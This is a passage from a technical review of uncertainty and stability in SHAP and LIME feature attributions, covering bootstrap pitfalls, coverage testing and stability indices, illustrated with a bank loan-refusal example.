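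The better evidence comes from a simulation with groups of five correlated features that mattered equally. As a single boosted model gained trees, one feature took a growing share of its group's importance. When the same number of trees was divided among independently trained models and their SHAP values were averaged, the share stayed flat. On a breast cancer dataset with 21 pairs of features correlated above 0.9, the average rank correlation between the feature importances of repeated runs was 0.376 for the best single model and 0.862 for averages over models that differed only in their seeds. These runs used the same data split, so the disagreement came entirely from training and model selection.

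Averaging makes the ranking more reproducible, but not always more accurate. In another simulation, only one of two correlated features affected the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the best single model assigned 6.8% of the importance to the irrelevant feature, while the paper's main averaging method assigned it 8.9%. At 0.95, the averaging method assigned it 17.3%. Some of the averaged models used the irrelevant feature, and none gave it negative importance that would have offset this in the average.

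Retraining can change attributions even if the trees keep all their splits. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) finds that small changes to the training data can make some people's attributions fragile just by changing the leaf outputs. The paper's own intervals need no retraining.

### Whether other models matter to the person refused

The applicant can object that the lender used only one model to refuse her loan, and that the results from 200 others are no more relevant than the opinions of loan officers who never saw her file.

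She is right when the question is why she was refused, and answering with an average could hide something serious. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Suppose that one in ten refits uses gender, with an attribution of 0.10, and that the bank deployed one of those. The average over refits is 0.01, which looks negligible, but gender added ten percentage points to this applicant's score. The first-mover study also accepts that an attribution crediting only $A$ is legitimate if the model uses $A$ and not $B$.

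The objection does not hold when someone reads the explanation as a fact about borrowers, for example that income predicts default better than salary payments do. Refitting would expose that mistake. Passing this check is still necessary but not sufficient, because all the refits could share the same gap in the data or the same misleading proxy. Even an attribution that appears in every refit need not correspond to a cause of default.

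It also fails when an auditor wants to know what reasons the bank's training procedure tends to produce, regardless of which model it happened to yield. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) criticises audits that report the chosen model's SHAP values without checking whether another accurate model would have explained the same decision differently.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) studies feature importance over a whole dataset and separates the explanation of a fixed model from the average explanation over the models that a learning procedure could produce. To estimate the average, it trains $k$ models on different training data and builds an interval from the t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

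A confidence interval for a feature's mean attribution across refits doesn't show how much the attribution varies between individual models. If income's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.10 between models, 100 independent refits determine the mean to within about ±0.02, but many individual models will differ from that mean by 0.10 or more. If the refits use bootstrap resamples, ±0.02 also understates the uncertainty for new customers, because all 100 resamples are drawn from the same original sample.

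Other models can matter to the applicant if she wants to contest the decision. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that clinical models with similar overall performance can give conflicting predictions for the same patient, which makes it harder to justify deploying any one of them. It suggests leaving cases with little agreement to experts. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) uses such disagreement to derive a lower bound on the probability that a person's prediction is wrong. For example, if 70% of equally good models predict that the applicant will default and 30% predict that she will not, at least 30% of them must be wrong, because only one of the two predictions can be correct. A model picked arbitrarily from the set therefore has at least a 30% probability of being wrong about her.

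This argument holds only if the refitted models are as good as the deployed one. Each bootstrap refit trains on only about 63% of the distinct customers and may predict worse, so the bank should check the refits' accuracy on held-out data before treating their disagreement as grounds for an appeal.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a companion to the first-mover study, proves that when equally acceptable models rank correlated features in opposite orders, no single ranking can order those features and agree with every model. For example, if one model ranks income above salary payments and another ranks it below, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. A fixed ranking has to contradict one of the models or leave the two features tied.

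The first-mover study's advice to banks is compatible with both sides. The bank keeps its single model and that model's attributions, and trains the other models only as an audit. It records the average ranking next to the deployed model's ranking and reports unstable, correlated features as a group. The bank could then tell the applicant that her income was part of the reason for the refusal, and that models trained on other customers often used her salary payments instead.

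## When a bootstrap interval is wrong

Whether the bank resamples stored rows or retrains its model, the ordinary bootstrap relies on two conditions. The rows must be roughly independent draws from one population, because the bootstrap redraws them as if they were. The statistic must vary smoothly with the data, so that a slightly different sample changes the result only slightly. Averages and regression coefficients meet this second condition, as long as the software doesn't choose which features to include in the regression.

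A bootstrap interval can be wrong for the largest value in a sample. Among the six predicted risks in the earlier loan example, the largest is 0.63. No resample can exceed it and 67% of resamples contain it, so the replicates make the maximum look nearly fixed. Yet six new customers would have an even chance of including someone with a higher risk. A larger sample doesn't help, because at least 63% of resamples contain the sample maximum at any sample size.

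### Features that the lasso drops

The lasso sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, so its output has a kink at the point where a coefficient reaches zero. Suppose a feature has no effect on the model's output. Its least-squares coefficient then varies around zero from one perturbation sample to the next, with a standard deviation of one standard error. Let the penalty move each coefficient one standard error towards zero, stopping at zero. Fresh samples then give a lasso coefficient of exactly zero 68% of the time. A row bootstrap centres its replicates on the estimate from the one sample that the bank has, so it gives a different figure:

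| Least-squares estimate in the bank's sample | Replicates with a lasso coefficient of zero |
|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 68% |
| 1 standard error | 48% |
| 2 standard errors | 16% |

If the penalty shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, more copies won't bring these figures closer to 68%, because the estimate is still just as likely to lie one or two standard errors from zero. Statisticians call such a bootstrap inconsistent. *Bootstrapping Lasso in Generalized Linear Models* (2024) attributes the failure to the lasso not reliably identifying which coefficients are truly zero, even in large samples.

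The repair that Chatterjee and Lahiri (2011), in *Bootstrapping Lasso Estimators*, proposed is to clean up the estimates before bootstrapping:

$$\tilde\beta_j=\hat\beta_j \ \text{ if } |\hat\beta_j|>a_n,\qquad \tilde\beta_j=0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

The bootstrap then generates its replicates around the cleaned coefficients. With a threshold above two standard errors, every row of the table would show 68%. In theory, the threshold $a_n$ must shrink to zero as $n$ grows, but more slowly than $\log n/\sqrt n$. One valid choice is $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.058 for 5,000 copies and would set a real effect of 0.05 to zero. Half or twice that threshold would also be valid, so the bank can't use the theory to choose among them. Such repairs also have a limit. In *Bootstrap Methods for Lasso-Type Estimators Under A Moving-Parameter Framework*, Cai and Lee show that none of the bootstraps they consider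 is reliable for all coefficients at once, and that the problem is worst for coefficients close to zero.

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws only $m$ of the $n$ rows for each replicate. With a tenth of the rows, the standard error is about 3.2 times as large, so an estimate that was two standard errors from zero is now only 0.63 standard errors away. If the penalty grows with the standard error, the estimate is zero in 59% of replicates, up from 16%. To apply the result to the full sample, the bank has to divide the spread of the replicates by the same 3.2.

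In the older version of LIME that Zhou and colleagues study, the lasso picks the features and ordinary least squares then estimates their coefficients. A coefficient jumps between zero and its full value depending on whether its feature is picked. The user also sets the number of features, so if that number is five and the model uses only three near the input, LIME picks the other two by chance. Today's default selects features without the lasso, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, but any rule that keeps the top few features produces the same jump.

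For tabular data, the simplest solution is to fit the regression on all features and shorten the list only for display. LIME samples each feature separately, and its kernel weight is a product of one factor per feature. Leaving out a feature therefore doesn't change the values that the other coefficients approach as the number of copies grows.

### Rankings with near-ties

Suppose debt and income have the same true attribution, so a fresh run ranks debt first half the time. In the bank's sample, debt happens to come out ahead by $z$ standard errors of the difference. The share of replicates that rank debt first is then about $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This share is 84% for $z=1$ and 95% for $z=1.645$. Because $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, the share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. For one explanation in ten, at least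 95% of the replicates will put two tied features in the same order.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that the ordinary bootstrap gets the distribution of ranks wrong whenever true values are tied or differ by only about a standard error. In one of their examples, five items are tied, and the estimate for one of them is a standard error too high while the other four are exactly right. The replicates rank that item too high on average (1.95 instead of 3), and its rank varies too little between them (a variance of 1.4 instead of 2).

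The theorem assumes a separate, independent sample for each item. Attributions do not meet this assumption because they are computed from the same rows, and SHAP values must also add up to a fixed total. The calculation for debt and income still holds because it uses the standard error of the difference, which accounts for any dependence between the two.

Smaller resamples help here as well. With a tenth of the rows, the misleading 95% falls to 70%. Hall and Miller tried smaller resamples on a ranking of 75 schools in New South Wales by exam results. The ordinary bootstrap gave intervals that averaged more than 14 places. Resampling 35.5% of each school's exams made the intervals 58% longer on average, and the longest interval covered 81% of the possible ranks. But small resamples also make real differences harder to detect. If debt leads by four standard errors, nearly all ordinary replicates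 rank it first, but only 90% do with a tenth of the rows and 66% with a hundredth.

In large samples, the ordinary bootstrap does correctly identify the set of ranks that a feature might take. The bank can therefore report that debt ranked anywhere from first to third, but it shouldn't treat the frequency of each rank as a probability. The bank can also bootstrap the difference between two attributions, which varies smoothly with the data, and call the features tied if the interval contains zero.

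### Coalitions drawn without replacement or in pairs

KernelSHAP's coalitions are often not independent draws. KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition of some sizes and samples from the rest, and it stores a repeatedly drawn coalition as one row with a higher weight, as *RelShap* explains. A bootstrap should therefore keep the completely evaluated sizes fixed and resample the other rows in proportion to how many times the explainer drew each one. Otherwise, a coalition drawn five times would count as a single draw.

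If an explainer has sampled $n$ of $N$ coalitions without replacement, ordinary resampling overstates the standard error by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-n/N}$, or 1.41 when $n = N/2$.

Aanes compared his symmetric bootstrap, which corrects for this, with the doubled half bootstrap, which the survey statisticians Antal and Tillé had proposed in 2014. The doubled half bootstrap first selects each coalition once with probability $n/N$. It then takes a random half of the remaining ones and includes each of those twice. In his two tests against fresh runs, the doubled half bootstrap did much worse than the symmetric one with few coalitions and equally well with many:

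| Bootstrap | 5 features, 16 coalitions | 16 features, 402 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| *shapr* | sometimes slightly too wide | too narrow for most features |
| Symmetric | slightly too narrow for the largest standard deviations | accurate |
| Doubled half | poor | accurate, almost identical to symmetric |

*shapr* samples coalitions with replacement, but in the small study its 16 coalitions were half of the 32 possible ones. Its bootstrap does not account for this large share, which may be why its standard deviations were sometimes too large. In the large study, the 402 coalitions were less than 1% of the 65,536 possible ones, so the effect was negligible. It would also have made the standard deviations too large, not too small. Aanes compared standard deviations rather than intervals, and notes that intervals would need more than his 300 replicates.

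He suspects that paired sampling contributed to the poor result of the doubled half bootstrap. With this technique, the default in *shapr*, an explainer that draws a coalition of two out of six features also evaluates the coalition of the other four. The errors of the two partly cancel. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that they cancel completely if interactions involve at most two features. Paired KernelSHAP then gives the exact Shapley values once it has enough coalitions to determine the regression. A bootstrap that resamples single coalitions breaks up the pairs and gives a nonzero error estimate for these exact values. If it resamples whole pairs, as Aanes does, every replicate that determines the regression gives the same exact values.

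### Exact zeros and very small samples

Suppose the bank refits its model 1,000 times, and gender adds 0.10 to the applicant's score in 2% of the refits and exactly zero in the rest. The 95% percentile interval runs from zero to zero, because it cuts off the top 2.5%. If gender mattered in 3% of the refits, the interval would run from zero to 0.10. *RoSHAP* avoids this jump by using a mixture that treats the share of zeros separately from the size of the other values. The estimated share of nonzero values is also uncertain. If none of 200 independent refits uses gender, the 95% upper limit for the share that would use it is about 1.5%.

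A fixed-model bootstrap can also give zero in every replicate when the true attribution isn't zero. Suppose age changes the applicant's score only when the explainer compares her with customers over 80, who make up 1% of the population. A random set of 100 background rows has a 37% chance of containing none of them. When that happens, every replicate gives age an attribution of exactly zero, and the interval has no width. Resampling the same rows can't add the missing customers, so the only solution is to use more background rows.

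Small samples cause problems even without zeros. If predicted risks are roughly normal, a nominal 95% percentile interval for their mean covers the true value only about 87% of the time with six customers, compared with close to 95% with 100. The standard t-interval for a mean corrects this, and with six customers it is about 44% wider. Another option is the smoothed bootstrap, which adds a small random amount to each resampled value. *Smoothed and Iterated Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Parameter Vectors* (2013) shows that smoothing reduces the coverage error of percentile regions from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. Smoothing suits predicted risks but not coalitions, because a coalition either contains a feature or doesn't.

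### Bias that every replicate shares

LIME's ridge penalty hardly matters at the default settings, but a user who wants a more local explanation may choose a narrow kernel. With two features, 5,000 copies and the default penalty of 1, the penalty multiplies each coefficient by about

$$\frac{s}{s+1},\qquad s=5000\times\frac{3}{16}\,e^{-1/(2\nu^2)},$$

where $s$ is the weighted sum of squares of the feature's ones and zeros around their mean. At the default kernel width of 1.06, the factor is 0.998. At a width of 0.3 it is 0.78, so a coefficient that would otherwise settle at 0.25 settles at 0.196. If the model's outputs vary by about 0.05 within a combination of bins, the standard error is only about 0.003, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.190 to 0.202. It misses 0.25 in practically every run, and the bootstrap gives no sign of this because each replicate applies the same penalty.

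Reducing the penalty helps. In simulations with penalised smooth curves, *Inference for penalized spline regression* (2017) found that coverage was worst at the full penalty, much better after an 80% cut, and best with no penalty. In the LIME example, an 80% cut would move the coefficient to 0.237, but the interval would still miss 0.25. The bank would do better to remove the penalty, since it has far more copies than features.

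Fitting a straight line to a curve also causes bias if the user wants the slope at the explained input. Robust bias correction estimates this bias with a more flexible polynomial, subtracts it and increases the standard error to account for the uncertainty in that estimate. *Coverage Error Optimal Confidence Intervals for Local Polynomial Regression* (2018) compared this correction with the usual alternative, choosing a narrower window. The correction gave better coverage in almost every case, and its intervals were no wider on average.

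SHAP users often rank features by their mean absolute attribution, which can be biased even if each attribution is unbiased. Suppose age has no effect on anyone's score, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The mean absolute attribution is then about 0.016, because negative errors don't cancel positive ones. Bootstrap replicates add a second error of the same size, which raises their mean absolute attribution to about 0.023. With 1,000 customers, the interval is narrow enough to exclude both the true value of zero and the bank's own estimate of 0.016.

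*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) replaces the absolute value with a smooth approximation that gets sharper as the sample grows. Squared errors have a simpler solution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) splits the random draws into two halves, computes the error from each half and multiplies the two. This removes the upward bias that comes from squaring a noisy estimate, because the product of two independent noise terms averages zero. In Gnasso's experiments with moderate sample sizes, this bias, when left uncorrected, was the only cause of low coverage.

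### Measuring the coverage rate

The bank can't tell by looking at an interval whether it is too narrow or in the wrong place. To measure the coverage rate, the bank needs a model whose true attributions it can compute. It then repeats the whole procedure many times, with new copies or coalitions, a new feature selection and a new bootstrap each time, and calculates the share of intervals that contain the true attribution. If the true coverage rate is 95%, the measured share has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points after 100 repetitions and 0.7 after 1,000.

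Mayer and Wüthrich used four features and an exponential formula for the value of a coalition, so they could compute the Shapley values exactly. They ran sampled KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The spread over the runs closely matched their formula for the standard error, even with only 256 draws. They didn't test intervals, but the same design would work for that.

A linear model would be too easy a test of bootstrap intervals. If the explainer fills in missing features from fixed background rows, KernelSHAP recovers a linear model's exact attributions once it has enough coalitions to determine the regression. With paired sampling, the same is true of any model with no interactions among three or more features. Every interval would then have zero width and contain the true value, so the test would show nothing about how the intervals perform on harder models.

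The value used as the truth must also be accurate. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026), which tests intervals for feature importance, approximates the truth with 10,000 simulated observations. Error in this approximation makes some good intervals appear to miss, so the measured coverage rates are slightly too low. An average coverage rate can also hide failures. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) finds that, in small samples, intervals from penalised regression cover coefficients near zero too often and large ones too rarely. The bank should therefore measure coverage separately for the two groups.

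Some published checks can miss wrong intervals. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether its bands contain new explanations from the same method. For a group of neural networks, the bands contained them 60.1% of the time, against an expected 60%, but a method that was always wrong by the same amount would pass equally well. Zhu and colleagues find moderately high to high correlations between the lengths of their intervals for tree models and the spread over 100 bootstrap refits, but these correlations would be the same if every interval were half as long.

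Studies where the truth is known have produced mixed results. Gnasso's intervals, which come from a formula rather than a bootstrap, covered the truth in 91–96% of 100 repetitions for each of five features, all within two standard errors of 95%. But the test used a linear model with independent features, and the target was each feature's importance over the whole population. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for learning causal explanations, tested bootstrap intervals on simulated systems with known causes. Its nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 82% of the time in the best setting. In the worst setting, where the data can't determine the causes, they covered it 39% of the time, and only 25% for features that were true causes. Attributions with larger standard errors still tended to have larger errors. Ahn and colleagues tested local attributions, but only without access to the model.

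None of these studies tests the interval that the bank would put around one applicant's KernelSHAP attribution, but the bank can test it on its own model. With ten features and 100 background rows, evaluating all 1,024 coalitions takes about 102,000 model calls. The bank can store the results and use them to compute the applicant's exact Shapley values for those rows. It can then draw 200 coalitions at a time from the stored results, bootstrap each draw and repeat this 1,000 times without calling the model again. The share of intervals that contain the exact value is the coverage rate for the error from sampling coalitions. To include the error from the choice of background rows, the bank would have to evaluate the coalitions on a much larger set of customers and draw a new 100 from it for each repetition.

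## Measuring stability, and what stability does not show

The bank has to know the true attributions to measure a coverage rate. A stability measure needs only the replicates, because it compares them with one another. The replicates can be cached resamples, fresh runs or refits, and the stability score describes only the source of randomness that produced them.

### Scores for one applicant

Suppose the bank's fuller model uses five features, and two runs of the explainer give the same applicant these attributions:

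| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Years in job | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Credit cards | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The standard deviation of an attribution across runs has the same formula as the bootstrap standard error. Sign agreement is the share of the $B$ replicates that have the same sign as the reported attribution $\hat\phi$:

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf 1\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(\hat\phi^*_b)=\operatorname{sign}(\hat\phi)\bigr].$$

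Suppose five runs give credit cards −0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, and debt 0.21, 0.20, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.18. The standard deviation is 0.014 for cards and 0.021 for debt. If the bank reports 0.01 for cards, 60% of the runs agree with its sign, compared with 100% for debt. Debt varies more, but its sign is much more consistent.

Cached replicates can inflate sign agreement when the true attribution is close to zero, and they can make a near-tie in a ranking look like a clear order.

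Jaccard overlap compares two sets of leading features, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The top three features in run 1 are debt, income and years in job, while those in run 2 are debt, income and age. The runs share two of the four features that appear in either set, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap can take only a few values for lists of a given length. For example, replacing one feature in a top five always gives 4/6, or 0.67.

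Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $\delta_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$, and there are $d$ features and no ties, then

$$\rho_S=1-\frac{6\sum_j\delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

With five features, the rank correlation is 0.90 when age and years in job swap adjacent ranks. With twelve features, the same swap would give 0.993. A correlation of 0.98 can therefore reflect different amounts of reordering, depending on how many features the model has. A swap at the top of the list lowers the correlation by the same amount as one at the bottom, although the applicant may hear only about the top features.

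### Two indices for LIME

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, separate the choice of features from the size of their coefficients. Both of their indices need $m$ fresh runs of LIME on the same input. The variables stability index (VSI) is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If run $a$ selects the set $F_a$ and every run selects $p$ features, then

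$$\text{VSI}=\frac{1}{\binom m2}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}.$$

The two top-three lists above would score 2/3, compared with a Jaccard overlap of 1/2 for the same disagreement.

The coefficients stability index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient in each run. For each feature $j$, it takes all pairs of runs that selected the feature and calculates the share $O_j$ of pairs whose intervals overlap. The index is the average over the features,

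$$\text{CSI}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}O_j,$$

where $F$ contains the features that at least two runs selected. If the intervals for debt are 0.16 to 0.20, 0.19 to 0.23 and 0.22 to 0.26, two of the three pairs overlap, so debt contributes 2/3.

CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot. Two independent estimates with the same standard error $s$ differ by more than $3.92s$ only 0.6% of the time, so correct 95% intervals overlap in about 99.4% of pairs. The rate is the same with 500 copies as with 50,000, because noisier coefficients also have wider intervals.

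A low CSI suggests instead that the intervals are too narrow. Visani and colleagues use a classical formula that doesn't fully account for the kernel weights. Suppose the kernel gives full weight to a tenth of the copies and almost none to the rest, and the residuals are equally large everywhere. The true standard error is then about 3.2 times what the formula gives, and only 62% of the pairs of intervals overlap.

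They tested the indices on 56,311 loan records from several Italian lenders. They trained a boosted-tree model on 20 features, then ran LIME ten times on one customer, with seven features per explanation. Visani (2023), in *Meaningful Insights*, his doctoral thesis, gives the settings and scores:

| Kernel width | Ridge penalty | VSI | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 89.44% | 92.7% |
| 1.3 | 0.001 | 14.17% | 57.46% |

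The indices clearly separate the two settings, but the test changed both the kernel and the penalty, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Wider kernels usually make LIME more stable. The VSI of 14.17% doesn't fit the description of the test. If ten runs each select seven of 20 features, pairs of runs must share an average of at least two features, which makes the VSI at least 28.6%. LIME may have been choosing from more than 20 columns.

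### When the measures disagree

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Consider two applicants for whom debt and income are the leading features, with independent and roughly normal errors:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| True attributions of debt and income | 0.101 and 0.100 | 0.30 and 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of each | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Pairs of runs with the same leading feature | 54% | over 99.9% |

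The attributions for applicant A are accurate to about 2%, but the order of her two main reasons is only slightly more reliable than chance. The attributions for applicant B vary twenty times as much, yet debt almost always ranks first. The bank should therefore choose the measure based on what it tells the applicant. If its letter lists reasons in order, the ranking matters, but if the letter states how far debt raised the score, the standard deviation matters more.

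Patel's experiment with rounded ages shows that a good rank score can hide large changes in the attributions. Across his six ways of rounding, the median Spearman correlation between the old and new KernelSHAP rankings never fell below 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three was 1. With twelve features, the correlation is 0.979 if age moves two places and the two features it passes move one place each. In the coarsest version, however, 94% of people kept their predicted class while their attribution for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the changes between repeated runs. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found similar attributions but different top-three lists.

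### The distance between two attributions

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, published in August, ask how much of a ranking a user can trust. They run the explainer many times on the same input and draw a smooth curve through each feature's attributions to estimate their distribution. If $p$ and $q$ are the curves for two features, the distance between them is

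$$\operatorname{dist}(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int\max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}.$$

This measure is one minus a Jaccard overlap, computed from areas under the curves instead of feature counts. It is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that don't overlap.

Conti and colleagues rank the features by their mean attribution over the runs. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features whose attribution distributions are all at least a chosen distance from one another. They set this distance at 0.9. (Their informal description mentions only neighbouring pairs, which is equivalent if the distributions are normal with equal spread.) If the distances are 0.97 between debt and income, 0.99 between debt and age, and 0.60 between income and age, then $k$ is 2, because income and age are too close.

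For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a gap $\Delta$ apart, the curves cross halfway between the means. The distance is then

$$\operatorname{dist}(p,q)=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}.$$

A gap of two standard deviations makes $z=1$ and $\Phi(z)=0.841$, so the distance is 0.683/0.841, or about 0.81. If the errors of the two features are also independent, the chance that a single run ranks them correctly is $\Phi(\Delta/(\sqrt2\,\sigma))$:

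| Gap in standard deviations | Distance | Chance that one run gives the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 92% |
| 2.7 | 0.90 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 99.8% |

More runs let us estimate the two curves more accurately, but they don't increase this distance. They do reduce the standard error of each mean. With 50 runs and a gap of two standard deviations, the difference between the two means has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/50}=0.2\sigma$. The gap is ten times as large, so the order of the means is practically certain even though the distance of 0.81 is below the threshold.

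So $k$-stability is a good guide for an applicant who gets the result of a single run, but a bank that averages 50 runs can trust more of the ranking than $k$ suggests. To raise the distance, the bank has to reduce the noise within each run. Sampling four times as many coalitions would roughly halve the standard deviation, which would widen the gap from two standard deviations to four and raise the distance from 0.81 to 0.98.

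The distance can also be small when the order is stable and large when two features are tied. Suppose the attributions of debt and income each have a standard deviation of 0.05 but rise and fall together, with debt always 0.01 higher. The order never changes, yet the distance is only 0.15 because it ignores the correlation. Now suppose the two attributions have the same mean, but one has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the other 0.012. The distance is 0.91, enough to pass the threshold, although the true order is a tie. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that such ties are a limitation of $k$-stability.

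### SHAP, LIME and DiCE

Their experiments used four datasets, on customer churn, diabetes, heart disease and mobile phone prices. For each dataset, they explained 50 test inputs 50 times each with SHAP, LIME, DiCE and a random baseline. DiCE looks for altered versions of an input that would get a different prediction. The study reports how often one method's $k$ was at least as high as another's, so ties count for both sides. Subtracting the ties gives the share of inputs for which a method was strictly better, here for a random forest:

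| Dataset | SHAP above LIME | LIME above SHAP | LIME above DiCE | DiCE above LIME | DiCE above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 70% | 4% | 66% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 26% | 68% | 12% | 36% |
| Mobile phones | 84% | 4% | 82% | 0% | 18% |

The overall order was the same for the other three types of model. On the churn and diabetes data, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run, so every distance was 1. Conti and colleagues put this down to the large number of samples. The comparison gave SHAP and LIME the same number of samples, but the two methods don't require the same amount of computation, because SHAP calls the model once per background row for each coalition.

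The distances for the three explainers changed little with the number of runs, though on the mobile phone data five runs made the features look further apart than they were. In simulations with LIME, $k$ fell as the true importances moved closer together, as expected from the formula. A lower threshold allows more overlap and produces a higher $k$.

A user who doesn't care about the order within the top $k$ features needs to check only that each one's attribution is far enough from that of every feature outside the group. By this standard, LIME's top six features on the churn data were separable from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four for only about 30%. A longer list can be more reliable than a shorter one if the shorter list's cutoff falls between two features with similar attributions.

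### From one applicant to a dataset

To summarise stability across its customers, the bank could score several comparisons for each of them and average the scores. But comparisons for the same customer tend to resemble one another, because some people's explanations are generally more stable than others'. With $n$ inputs, $m$ comparisons per input, a variance of $\sigma^2$ for a single score and a correlation of $\rho$ between scores for the same input, the variance of the mean score is

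$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With 100 inputs, five comparisons per input and a correlation of 0.5 between comparisons on the same input, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 500 comparisons therefore provide about as much information as 167 independent ones, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent should be about 1.7 times as wide.

The bootstrap can account for this if it resamples whole inputs, keeping all the comparisons for an input together. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, did this in a study of models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. He chose 100 traffic records, half of them attacks, and created up to five slightly altered versions of each record for every model. He kept a version only if the predicted class stayed the same and the predicted probability of an attack changed by no more than 0.05. He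 then used TreeSHAP to explain the predictions for the original and altered versions. TreeSHAP has no run-to-run noise here, so the study measures robustness to input changes.

This produced 463 to 480 comparisons per model. Tolay averaged the scores for each original record and then resampled the records 10,000 times:

| Model | Records | Mean top-five overlap (95% interval) | Mean relative change in attributions |
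|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99 | 0.885 (0.863–0.907) | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 100 | 0.866 (0.845–0.886) | 0.162 |
| XGBoost | 98 | 0.783 (0.763–0.804) | 0.189 |

For the decision tree, the median change over single comparisons was 0.037, but the mean over records was 0.162 because a minority of records had large changes. The average change was 0.279 for attacks and 0.046 for harmless traffic, so a single figure for the whole dataset would mislead an analyst who mostly wants explanations of attacks.

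The intervals for the random forest and the decision tree overlap, but this doesn't settle whether one is more stable. The explanations for both models cover the same records, so resampling the per-record differences would give a better comparison. Either way, the results apply only to these three trained models, because resampling records can't show whether another random forest would be equally stable.

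Patel also resampled people 2,000 times, keeping each person's runs together. His five LIME runs per person give ten pairs of runs each, or 1,200 pairs in all, from only 120 people. The typical change in LIME's coefficient for age between runs was 0.00223, with a 95% interval from 0.00201 to 0.00243. KernelSHAP's typical change was 0.0003, with an interval from 0.00026 to 0.00039. More runs per person would measure each person's noise more precisely but would provide no information about people outside the sample.

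### From stable to correct

Stable explanations can be wrong. If a bank told every refused applicant "debt 0.25, income 0.15", its explanations would have a standard deviation of zero, a Jaccard overlap and rank correlation of 1, and the maximum $k$-stability. Patel uses an explainer that always returns the same answer to separate stability from correctness. Visani and colleagues likewise warn that repeated LIME explanations can agree with each other and still match the model poorly.

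Patel points out that KernelSHAP forces the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the average, so a correct sum does not show that the individual attributions are right. The sums matched to within rounding error in his 3,240 explanations. In the earlier regression with three coalitions, the attributions of 0.133 and 0.267 were wrong but still added up to exactly 0.40.

Someone can also build a model whose explanations are stable but misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), which Patel cites, that an adversary can make either method produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model. The attack works because both methods query the model on unrealistic inputs.

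Suppose the bank's model first checks whether an input looks like a real customer. It decides by gender if the input looks real, and by debt if it looks artificial, with a combination of features that hardly anyone has. If the check works well, the model decides most of the explainer's queries by debt. Debt then comes out as the main reason in run after run, even though the model decides every real applicant's case by gender. More copies would make the bank more confident in the wrong reason.

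Local explanations can mislead even without deliberate deception, according to *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025), a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound local method should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on features that do. They report that LIME and local Shapley values break this rule even when they are computed exactly and the features are independent.

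A locally irrelevant feature can get credit when a model uses different features for different customers. Suppose the bank scores employees 1 if their debt is high, self-employed people 1 if their income is low, and everyone else 0. Half of the background customers are employees, half have high debt and half have low income, and these traits are independent. The applicant is an employee with high debt and a low income. Her score is 1, and changing only her income would not alter it.

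Her exact Shapley values are nevertheless 0.375 for debt, 0.125 for income and zero for employment type. Income gets a quarter of the credit because some coalitions replace her employment type, and her low income then lowers the prediction for the self-employed copies. LIME with its default kernel converges to coefficients of about 0.57 for debt and 0.43 for income. The Shapley values are exact for the chosen background, and a larger perturbation sample would only bring LIME's estimates closer to those coefficients.

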